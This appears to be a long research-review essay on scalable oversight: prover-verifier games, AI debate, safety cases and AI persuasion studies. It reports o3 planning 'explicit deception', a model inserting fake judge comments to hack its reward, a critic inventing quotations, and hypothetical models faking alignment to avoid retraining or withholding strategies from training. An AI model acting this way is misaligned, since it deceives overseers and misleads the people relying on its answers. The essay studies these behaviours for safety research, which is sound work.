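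Reward-seeking also requires the model to have beliefs about a grader that change what it does. It does not have to involve deceit. For example, the late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed honesty would be rewarded.

A model intends to deceive when it tries to make someone believe something it takes to be false. Reward-seeking can lead to this. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, the late version of o3 planned to make the promise and break it, called this "explicit deception" in its reasoning, and went ahead. A model might also deceive for another purpose, such as avoiding retraining by pretending to share its developers' aims. The experiments with invented documents can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal.

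The remedy depends on why the model gives misleading answers. If it misleads unintentionally because its grader was poorly informed, developers can give the grader the missing evidence, as in the corrected QuALITY experiment. If the model seeks reward, a better grader improves its behavior mainly where it expects to be graded. A model that deceives to protect its own goals would behave well under a better grader, as an honest model would, so developers would need other evidence to distinguish them, such as the model's private reasoning or its conduct when it believes nobody is checking.

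## Training for solutions that people can check: prover-verifier games

In the corrected QuALITY experiment, the model became more accurate once its grader had the evidence. But a grader with all the evidence can still miss a mistake if the answer is hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to write answers that are easy to check. They adapted a game that Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions to math problems, and a weaker model, the verifier, judges whether they are correct.

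In the ideal outcome, an honest prover writes only correct solutions and the verifier accepts them all (a hit rate of 100%), while rejecting every wrong solution that a dishonest prover could write (a false alarm rate of zero). Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover responds, this is the only outcome in which neither side could do better. The proof assumes idealized players, so it doesn't guarantee the same for real neural networks.

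### One round of the game

The problems were grade-school word problems with known answers. The prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute.

A round begins with the verifier, which receives equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions and learns to give the correct ones higher scores. The prover then trains by reinforcement learning. For each problem, a prompt assigns it at random to a helpful or a sneaky role. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and tells the model not to point it out. The prover writes several solutions, the verifier gives each a score V, and the reward is

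s × r × (V − average V) if V is above average, and −1 otherwise.

Here s is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and r is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. Suppose the prover writes the same four solutions in both roles, and their average score is 0.5.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1.4 | 0.9 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
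| B, wrong | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| C, correct | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| D, wrong | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover learns to write more solutions like A, and the sneaky prover learns to write more like B. Solution C is correct, but the helpful prover gets a lower reward for it than for B, which is wrong but convincing. Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first because training went better that way.

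In the next round, the verifier's training examples include solutions like B, labeled as wrong. If the verifier's score for B falls to −0.2, the average falls to 0.2 and the sneaky prover earns −1 for B, so it has to find another way to fool the verifier. Both models restart each round from their original weights, and only the verifier's examples change. Any improvement in the helpful prover from one round to the next therefore comes from training against a verifier that was trained on more convincing wrong solutions.

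### What people could judge in 45 seconds

For comparison, the researchers trained the same prover only to get correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, included several methods for each problem, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

They then had 75 contractors make 15,983 judgments of solutions from the different models, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions, so nobody could score well by accepting most of them. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on less optimized solutions. For example, if their error rate rose from 15% to 30% with no bias toward accepting or rejecting, d′ would fall from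 about 2.1 to 1.0.

People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, they did as well as they had with the starting model, which had learned from derivations written by people. The game thus kept solutions as clear as they had been at the start, but no clearer, while the model became better at math.

The wrong solutions in this test were mistakes the helpful prover made without being told to mislead. People caught them about as well as they caught the starting model's mistakes, at least in short math problems.

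Part of the contrast with the correctness-only model may come from the scoring. The contractors had to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but the researchers counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. A contractor who rejected a garbled solution that happened to reach the right answer was therefore marked wrong, though rejecting it was arguably sensible. Kirchner and colleagues report overall accuracy, so their results don't show whether people became more willing to accept solutions in general.

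The evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker. In a pilot study, 10 contractors who had a minute for each solution correctly identified a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions, but that share fell from round to round. However, they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the trend. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

The sneaky prover's solutions show how its deception changed between rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In the third, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic in the third-round solution is all correct, so a reader can find the mistake only by going back to the problem.

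Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that clarity for a small model carried over to people. The result also depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced padded, repetitive text. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a similar verifier.

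### The legibility tax

The clearer model was also less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI says the game achieved half of the gain from training for correctness alone, which would put the starting model at about 40%. The lost accuracy is called the legibility tax, a term Kirchner and colleagues take from their co-author Leike.

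The tax can cancel the benefit to readers. Suppose readers misjudge 15% of the clearer model's solutions and 30% of the other model's, with the same rates for correct and wrong solutions. Out of 100 solutions, the clearer model gets 40 wrong, and readers accept 6 of them. The other model gets only 20 wrong, but readers again accept 6. They also accept 56 of its correct solutions, compared with 51 from the clearer model. With these numbers, readers would do slightly better with the less clear model. Clarity would matter more if a model's wrong answers were deliberate, because higher accuracy on ordinary problems would then offer little protection.

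Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had made the tax larger than necessary by using one text as both the model's reasoning and its explanation. They suggested training one model to find the answer and another to explain it. They also worried that training pressure on a model's reasoning might teach the model to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee tested this division of labor. They first trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's work in a checkable form without changing its answer. A sneaky translator receives the true answer and argues for a wrong one, while the verifier learns to tell the two translators' solutions apart. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translator's versions got 56.9%. A prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3%, compared with 9.6% for the untrained model, which is only about a quarter of the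 solver's improvement.

That nearly removes the tax, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check the translations. They report only that the text generally became shorter and more structured. Their models were small (7 billion parameters for the solver and translator, 1.5 billion for the verifier), and the problems were again grade-school math. The ordinary game may have done so badly partly because its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

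A faithful translator also has to explain the solver's wrong answers, here 43% of the total. Kim and Lee's reward deducts points when a wrong answer gets an above-average verifier score, but it deducts more when the score is below average. The translator therefore does best by making a wrong answer slightly more convincing than its other attempts, whereas a reader would want the explanation to expose the mistake.

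Even a perfect translation would not show how the solver reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues accept this because they call a solution legible if a reader can verify it, whatever reasoning produced it. That is enough for a word problem, but not for readers of an alignment proposal who also want to judge the reasoning that led to it.

### The same skill in both roles

The helpful and sneaky provers are a single model with two prompts. When a solution fits the prompted role, its reward rises with the verifier's score, so in both roles the model learns what raises that score.

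Another version of the reward gave the prover a fixed penalty whenever a solution's correctness didn't match the prover's role, and otherwise the verifier's score. The helpful and sneaky solutions soon had such different styles that a very small model could tell them apart. The verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues think it learned to recognize the styles instead of checking the math. With the main reward, the two roles' solutions were almost indistinguishable by the last round. A sneaky prover is therefore most useful for training when its solutions look just like helpful ones.

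In a late round, the sneaky prover tries to fool a verifier that has trained on thousands of earlier deceptive solutions, but the human contractors who read its solutions have had no such training. People might judge solutions better with the trained verifier's help, although Kirchner and colleagues did not test this.

A developer could train the two provers separately and delete the sneaky one. The researchers already trained separate sneaky provers to attack their verifiers. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Deleting the sneaky prover would remove a model trained to write subtle errors, but the helpful prover would still have learned what convinces the verifier. Nobody has measured how much more training it would need to convince the verifier of wrong answers.

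Leaving out the sneaky role from the beginning looks less promising. In the closest experiment, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover with no assigned role to maximize the verifier's score, much as in RLHF, then retrained the verifier on the prover's correct and wrong solutions. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly across rounds. This result comes from the same flawed pilot, and the prover was also rewarded for convincing wrong answers. They did not test a prover rewarded only for correct, convincing solutions, with no sneaky role in training.

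### Tasks without an answer key

The game needs ground truth to train the verifier and to decide whether each reward is positive or negative. Suppose people supply the labels instead, and solution B in the table persuades them that it is correct despite its mistake. B would earn +0.5 in the helpful role and −0.5 in the sneaky role. The helpful prover would learn to make the mistake, and the sneaky prover would learn to stop showing it to the verifier.

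Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained on many subjects with known answers would also write clearly about subjects without them. They trained on a single set of problems, so they have no evidence either way. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* discusses a similar way to select AI systems, by finding the process that does best on questions with verifiable answers and then using it on questions without them. This could work if the same habits of reasoning lead to the truth on both kinds of question. But a process that succeeds on verifiable questions by learning how the answers are checked would also pass this selection.

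*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* proposes an approach that requires less of human evaluators, who would nudge AI agents toward truth-seeking without having to know the right answer. But the approach does not work if the agents are already badly misaligned, for instance if they are pretending to share their developers' aims.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) also show, in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, that the 2021 version of the game, which Kirchner and colleagues built on, has important theoretical limitations. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most work on verifying AI answers either uses verification to train a model or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. It instead studies a person who reviews a finished answer and may misjudge it, which is closer to the situation of someone reading an alignment proposal. Kirchner and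 colleagues' 45-second test remains the main evidence that prover-verifier training helps human readers.

### Training for correctness without persuasiveness

Michael Dickens, who writes the newsletter Philosophical Multicore, would like AI systems to be unusually good at being right and unusually bad at persuading people of anything wrong. He worries that even a well-meaning superintelligence might develop a persuasive but badly mistaken ethical theory, and that people would follow it. He argues that training an AI on professional philosophers' ratings of its arguments would increase this risk.

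His tentative suggestion is to train on human approval but penalize the model when people approve an answer that is provably wrong. Using the symbols from the discussion of RLHF, where q is the share of correct answers and h and f are the rates at which people approve correct and wrong ones, and giving the penalty the same size as the reward,

average reward = q × h − (1 − q) × f.

The only change from ordinary approval training is the minus sign, which makes convincing wrong answers reduce the model's reward. But if the model can't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, a more persuasive style raises h and f together. With 80% of answers correct, a 10-point rise in both adds 8 points of reward and subtracts only 2, so the model would still learn to be persuasive whether or not its answers are right. To prevent this, the penalty for a convincing wrong answer would have to be four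 times the reward for a convincing right one. For a model that is right 95% of the time, it would have to be nineteen times the reward.

Dickens says his sketch probably wouldn't work, for the same reasons he thinks reinforcement learning can't prevent misalignment in general, and he is unsure whether it would reduce or increase risk overall. He also wants a model that really is bad at persuading people of falsehoods, not one that pretends to be to earn a reward. A reward-seeking model, like the reward-seeking versions of o3, might hold back only on questions where it expected that someone could prove it wrong, and stay persuasive on the philosophical questions that worry Dickens.

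In an earlier post, *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?*, Dickens considered avoiding the problem with formal proofs. He asked Claude for three new impossibility proofs in ethics and found one somewhat interesting and the other two uninteresting. A reader noticed that the first proof introduced an axiom that its argument never used. Even a good proof of this kind shows only that people must either give up one of its axioms or accept its conclusion. They would still have to choose, and an AI system could try to persuade them either way.

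## Training two AIs to persuade a judge: debate

A prover-verifier game needs known correct answers, which many questions in alignment research don't have. Debate avoids this requirement by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each system is rewarded for winning, so both learn to persuade. Researchers hope that arguing for the true answer is easier, because a liar must keep a whole story consistent while its opponent only has to expose one false claim in it.

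Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the game at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In a small first test, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each handwritten digit. The competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

In a longer debate, the judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large program. A second system claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function step by step, the second disputes a single step that relies on a software library, and soon they disagree only about which version of the library the company uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

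An argument with ten branches at each of six levels has a million final steps, but a debate follows a single path to one of them. Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions come with a proof quick to check.

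### Judges who cannot read the story

The best-known evidence for debate comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The experiments used QuALITY, the set of reading questions that Wen and colleagues also used in their RLHF study. Two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story, then argued over three rounds for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw the arguments but not the story. Debaters could quote the story, and a tool showed the judge which quotations matched the text exactly.

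Other judges questioned a single adviser, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. The adviser argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position. The analysts in Anthropic's trial were also in this position, with an agent that argued for an option chosen by coin flip.

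| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who can read the stories score about 89% on such questions, so debate brought human judges close to that level. Letting judges question the debaters did not change human accuracy.

### Why an opponent changes the effect of persuasion

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive without training them. A model wrote several drafts of each argument, often 16, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Like the judge, the second model had not seen the story and was not told which answer was true. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did.

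Signal detection theory helps explain the difference. Suppose a single adviser gives a judge right and wrong answers equally often. She accepts 73% of the right answers and 27% of the wrong ones, so she is correct 73% of the time. If better rhetoric makes every answer one standard deviation more appealing, she accepts 95% of right answers and 66% of wrong ones, and her accuracy falls to about 64%. Her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) is still 1.2, but her threshold for accepting an answer (the criterion) has fallen from 0 to −1. If the adviser always persuaded her, she would be right half the time.

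In a debate between equally good advisers, the judge would pick the right answer about 80% of the time. If both advisers improve their rhetoric equally, the figure stays at 80%, because she can accept only one answer and her choice depends on how much more convincing it is than the other. Debate therefore stops a persuasive adviser from exploiting a general readiness to say yes.

That explains why persuasion did no harm, but not why it helped. Accuracy rises only if better rhetoric helps the debater with the true answer more than it helps the liar. Khan and colleagues found this pattern in a tournament among 20 debaters. Models argued better for right answers than for wrong ones, and the difference was larger for more persuasive models. Stronger debaters also used more genuine quotations, and a story presumably contains more good quotations that support the right answer. With single advisers,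 selection helped wrong answers more. The researchers suspect that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending right answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

The quotations were probably essential. Model judges did best when debaters could present only quotations, worse when debaters could add arguments, and worst when debaters could present only arguments. Arguments helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. Without the tool that checked quotations, a debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have had no way to tell.

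### Later tests

*Training language models to win debates with self-play improves judge accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), trained a model by having it debate copies of itself. Judges became more accurate, but the questions again came from QuALITY and the debaters had information that the judge lacked. That gap is convenient for an experiment, but a reviewer of alignment research usually has the same documents as the AI author and instead lacks time or understanding.

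*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested debate with model judges on several kinds of task. Debate beat the single adviser, but it was not significantly better than letting judges answer without the article. The paper calls the single adviser a weak baseline because it argues for the wrong answer half the time. If an adviser chose its own answers and was right 90% of the time, a reader who always trusted it would also be right 90% of the time. Assigning the adviser's answer by coin flip is reasonable only when it represents an adviser whose aims the reader has no grounds to trust.

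*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but all four games worked less well as the system grew stronger relative to the overseer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges without a hidden text. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% when judges questioned a single adviser.

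The rise after debate was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than that suggests. Correct answers from the 92 people rose from 38 to 53. Coin tosses could plausibly have produced the final score, and chance could also explain the difference between the two groups' final scores. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, which gave it more room to improve. In debate's favor, two other groups that read debates before discussing them also improved, by 11 and 4 points, though neither gain was significant. Results for model judges varied more. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (not quite significant), and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%.

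*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks still work when an opponent can answer them. Two models argued about who was guilty in a detective story, and 369 people each judged one debate. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, rely on logical fallacies or keep returning to an early claim. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

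The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so casual rhetoric may have less effect. They gave the tricks to only one side at a time. Two systems that train against each other could both learn the tricks, and equal skill would cancel out, as in the example above. A trick is more dangerous to debate if it works better for false answers than for true ones, but the 8.6 points are an average over both. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of that difference may come from the stories themselves.

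Only 30% of the judges could say which side had used a trick, and those who could were less likely to rule for that side. Judges who based their explanation on physical evidence reached the right verdict 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. That fits the result with quotations, though careful judges may be both more likely to look at evidence and more likely to be right.

### Training against a critic

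Debate is meant to be a training method, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that use in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They first trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to write solutions to competition-style math problems that a weaker model, acting as the judge, would approve. The approval rate kept rising after accuracy began to fall. Among other things, the model had learned to insert fake comments from the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete.

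In the debate version, a copy of the same model criticized each solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes the solution failed to win. The judge now remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones throughout training. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key. More importantly, it stayed near its peak. On problems without an answer key, developers would not know when accuracy had started to fall and so could not stop training in time.

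The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues note that the limit also stops a critic from properly explaining a subtle mistake.

Telling the critic to be fair didn't work either. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely conceded anything, because it got no reward for conceding. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solutions it was criticizing. Letting the solution's author reply restored much of the lost accuracy. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems stop competing and work together to reduce their disagreement to simple points that a weak judge can verify.

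### Obfuscated arguments

These debates were all short, and the most serious objection to debate concerns long ones. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems. The researchers devised rules against several dishonest tactics, such as evasion and ambiguous wording, but had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

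Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. An honest debater uses a standard test to show that it is not prime, so it must have smaller prime factors. A dishonest debater denies this, picks some number X, and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these two claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. Anyone who could reliably tell could factor the number, which nobody has publicly done. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the proof behind the honest debater's test must contain an error, although she can't locate it.

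Barnes and Christiano think a judge would see through this example, because one argument plainly depends on a much harder problem than the other does. They couldn't find such a difference in the physics debates.

Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 steps, and a flawed argument for it has exactly one wrong step. A judge who checks five steps at random will accept every sound argument and 95% of the flawed ones. She would have to check 90 steps to catch 90% of the flawed arguments, so the debate would save her almost no work. Clearer writing doesn't help her, because every step may already be easy to understand.

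The mathematical result from 2018 avoids the problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find the error. Real debaters may know that a conclusion is false without being able to show why. For example, an expert may have learned from experience that an approach goes wrong, but be unable to convince an outsider step by step. Much of what researchers call good judgement in alignment may be knowledge of this kind.

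### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply with a different game, in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether that estimate is too high or too low. The game continues with that claim.

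In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the judge decides in each round whether the estimator's new probabilities fit its earlier one. The prover wins points if they are inconsistent in the direction it predicted and loses points otherwise. In the last round, the judge rules directly on the remaining claim. The points at stake grow each round, for instance from 10 to 100 to 1,000, so one late success outweighs all the prover's earlier losses.

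In the RSA-2048 example, a dishonest prover makes the two claims about X. The estimator can call each one 50% likely while holding that they can't both be true. The prover doesn't know which estimate is too high, so its guesses are no better than a coin flip and on average it gains nothing. An honest prover can do better, because an estimator that denies a true claim must eventually contradict itself or give a false answer to a question the judge can settle.

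This works for honest provers only if their arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose again that a true conclusion needs all 100 steps. An estimator that gives each step a 99% chance, and treats the steps as independent, can give the conclusion only a 37% chance, yet the prover cannot point to any large error. If the conclusion instead rests on ten independent pieces of evidence, any six of which would be enough, an estimator that gives each piece only an 80% chance still gives the conclusion about a 97% chance.

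When an honest argument is unstable, the game rejects it along with the dishonest ones. Instability therefore makes the game miss useful answers but not accept false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should distrust an argument that depends on exact probabilities for many vague claims. Barnes, commenting on the proposal online, admired the mathematics but said it did not solve her original examples. She had asked how to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and this game rejects both. Nobody knows how many important truths have a stable argument, so it is unclear how much this limitation matters.

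The proof also assumes that the two systems have similar knowledge and computing power. If the prover is a much stronger model, it may be able to hide a flaw it has identified. The first version of the proof also had an error in its definition of stability, which was found and corrected by three researchers who later joined as authors.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to try training language models on this game. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the prover's behavior barely changed. Guan and Hou attribute this to a basic mismatch between the game's incentives and how models learn. But their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and in a sample debate the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Larger models might at least be able to play the game. The experiment did not test obfuscated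 arguments.

### What debate would have to guarantee

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), works out what a company would need to show before it could trust a debate-trained AI system with research. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The researchers imagine a system somewhat better than people at AI research. One copy works in an isolated data center and sends back reports like research papers. Another answers developers' questions and can affect the world only by persuading them.

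The company would have to defend four claims: that the system has learned to play the debate game about as well as possible, that playing well means being honest in all but a small share of cases, that the share of dishonest answers does not grow during use because training continues, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. For example, if 1% of answers are dishonest and the system gives 200 answers between rounds of training, about two will be dishonest, and the company would have to show that two dishonest answers cannot cause a disaster.

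The claim about learning to play well fails if a system deliberately avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use an effective objection that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out, although they list some early ideas. The claim about honesty requires a game in which obfuscated arguments lose, and they rely on prover-estimator debate to provide one. They do not believe anyone can currently make a strong case for safety this way.

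Honesty also depends on the human judges answering correctly often enough on the questions that finally reach them. The sketch leaves out value judgements and covers only topics where the researchers expect people to have less systematic bias. Irving, who co-wrote it, said in the online discussion with Barnes that people love to be optimistic about whether new safety schemes will work, and that many organizations plan to use methods like debate for automated safety research. If judges share that optimism, both debaters will learn to appeal to it.

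The known way to build a stable argument is to collect independent evidence, so judges must also be able to tell whether evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person given three pieces of evidence can do this. Bowkis and colleagues consider human judgement unreliable on this task, among others.

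## AI against expert human persuaders: what makes a message persuasive

Debaters learn to say whatever persuades their judge, so it matters what persuades people. Most of the evidence comes from politics. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that compared AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders, across 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

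### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted about the policy with a persuader, and rated their agreement again. The policies included keeping the monarchy and raising the state pension age. The persuader was either an AI model or a person, and nobody told participants which. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

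There were four groups of human persuaders. The first was ordinary survey participants, and the second was the top performers in a three-week tournament with 1,154 entrants. The third was debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The fourth was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations.

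| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.4 pence and the AI increased it by 17.2 pence, nearly three times as much. In a November revision of the paper, the ratio is above three. The ratio is less certain than the AI's 10.8 pence lead, because the canvassers' true effect could have been anywhere from zero to about 13 pence.

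### Speed, length and facts

The debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI models wrote 294 words almost instantly. To find out whether this explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to improve the debaters. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practiced against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

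The researchers then limited the AI to shorter, slower replies of about 51 words and 92 seconds each. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

Participants rated the slower AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell only about half as much. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from 37 to 12. Across all groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion.

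That is strong evidence that quantity matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of facts. A short message also has less room for examples and replies to objections, and the researchers limited length and speed together. The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters tied with an AI that made 12 claims per conversation, while they made only about 4.6, judging by the size of their improvement.

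*Just the Facts* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of facts from that of length. The researchers had an AI model argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. When they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, only 5.7% of believers ended up on the skeptical side of the scale, compared with 16.5% normally. When they asked it to be brief, the conversations shrank from 1,226 words to 588 and contained about a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of persuasion. Facts therefore seem to matter a great deal, but past a certain number, more of them may add little.

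A good research explanation similarly gives the reader relevant facts in a sensible order and answers the question she has just asked. Participants who said they had learned a lot and heard strong arguments were describing what a clear explanation should do.

### What made some models more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that shows which changes to a model make it more persuasive and how they affect its accuracy. This is the *Science* study that Simon summarized. In it, 76,977 people in the UK discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The researchers also rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, mostly with an AI model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

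| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | +1.6 | Higher, among models tuned the same way |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, similar size | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, within chance | +4.9 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
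| Tailoring to the person | +0.4 | Not reported |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text. OpenAI did this training for its own product, not for the experiment. It made more difference than the 3.2 points the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

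The reward model in the third row learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model chose one. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Khan and colleagues used the same kind of selection to make their debaters more persuasive.

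The researchers tried eight prompts, and the one that asked for facts and evidence worked best. Conversations using that prompt moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on well-known persuasion techniques, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

The researchers call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density. When they compared prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75% among models that their developers had post-trained.

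### More claims, and more false ones

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other prompts. For the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, the researchers estimate 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation.

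The reader of the most persuasive conversation therefore sees about 15 true claims and between 6 and 7 false ones, compared with 5 true and 1 false in the average conversation. If she has time to check only five claims, chosen at random, she leaves about 5 false claims unchecked in the most persuasive conversation and about 0.1 in the average one. Each claim may be clear and easy to look up, but she doesn't have time to check them all. Reviewers of a dense research report can face the same problem.

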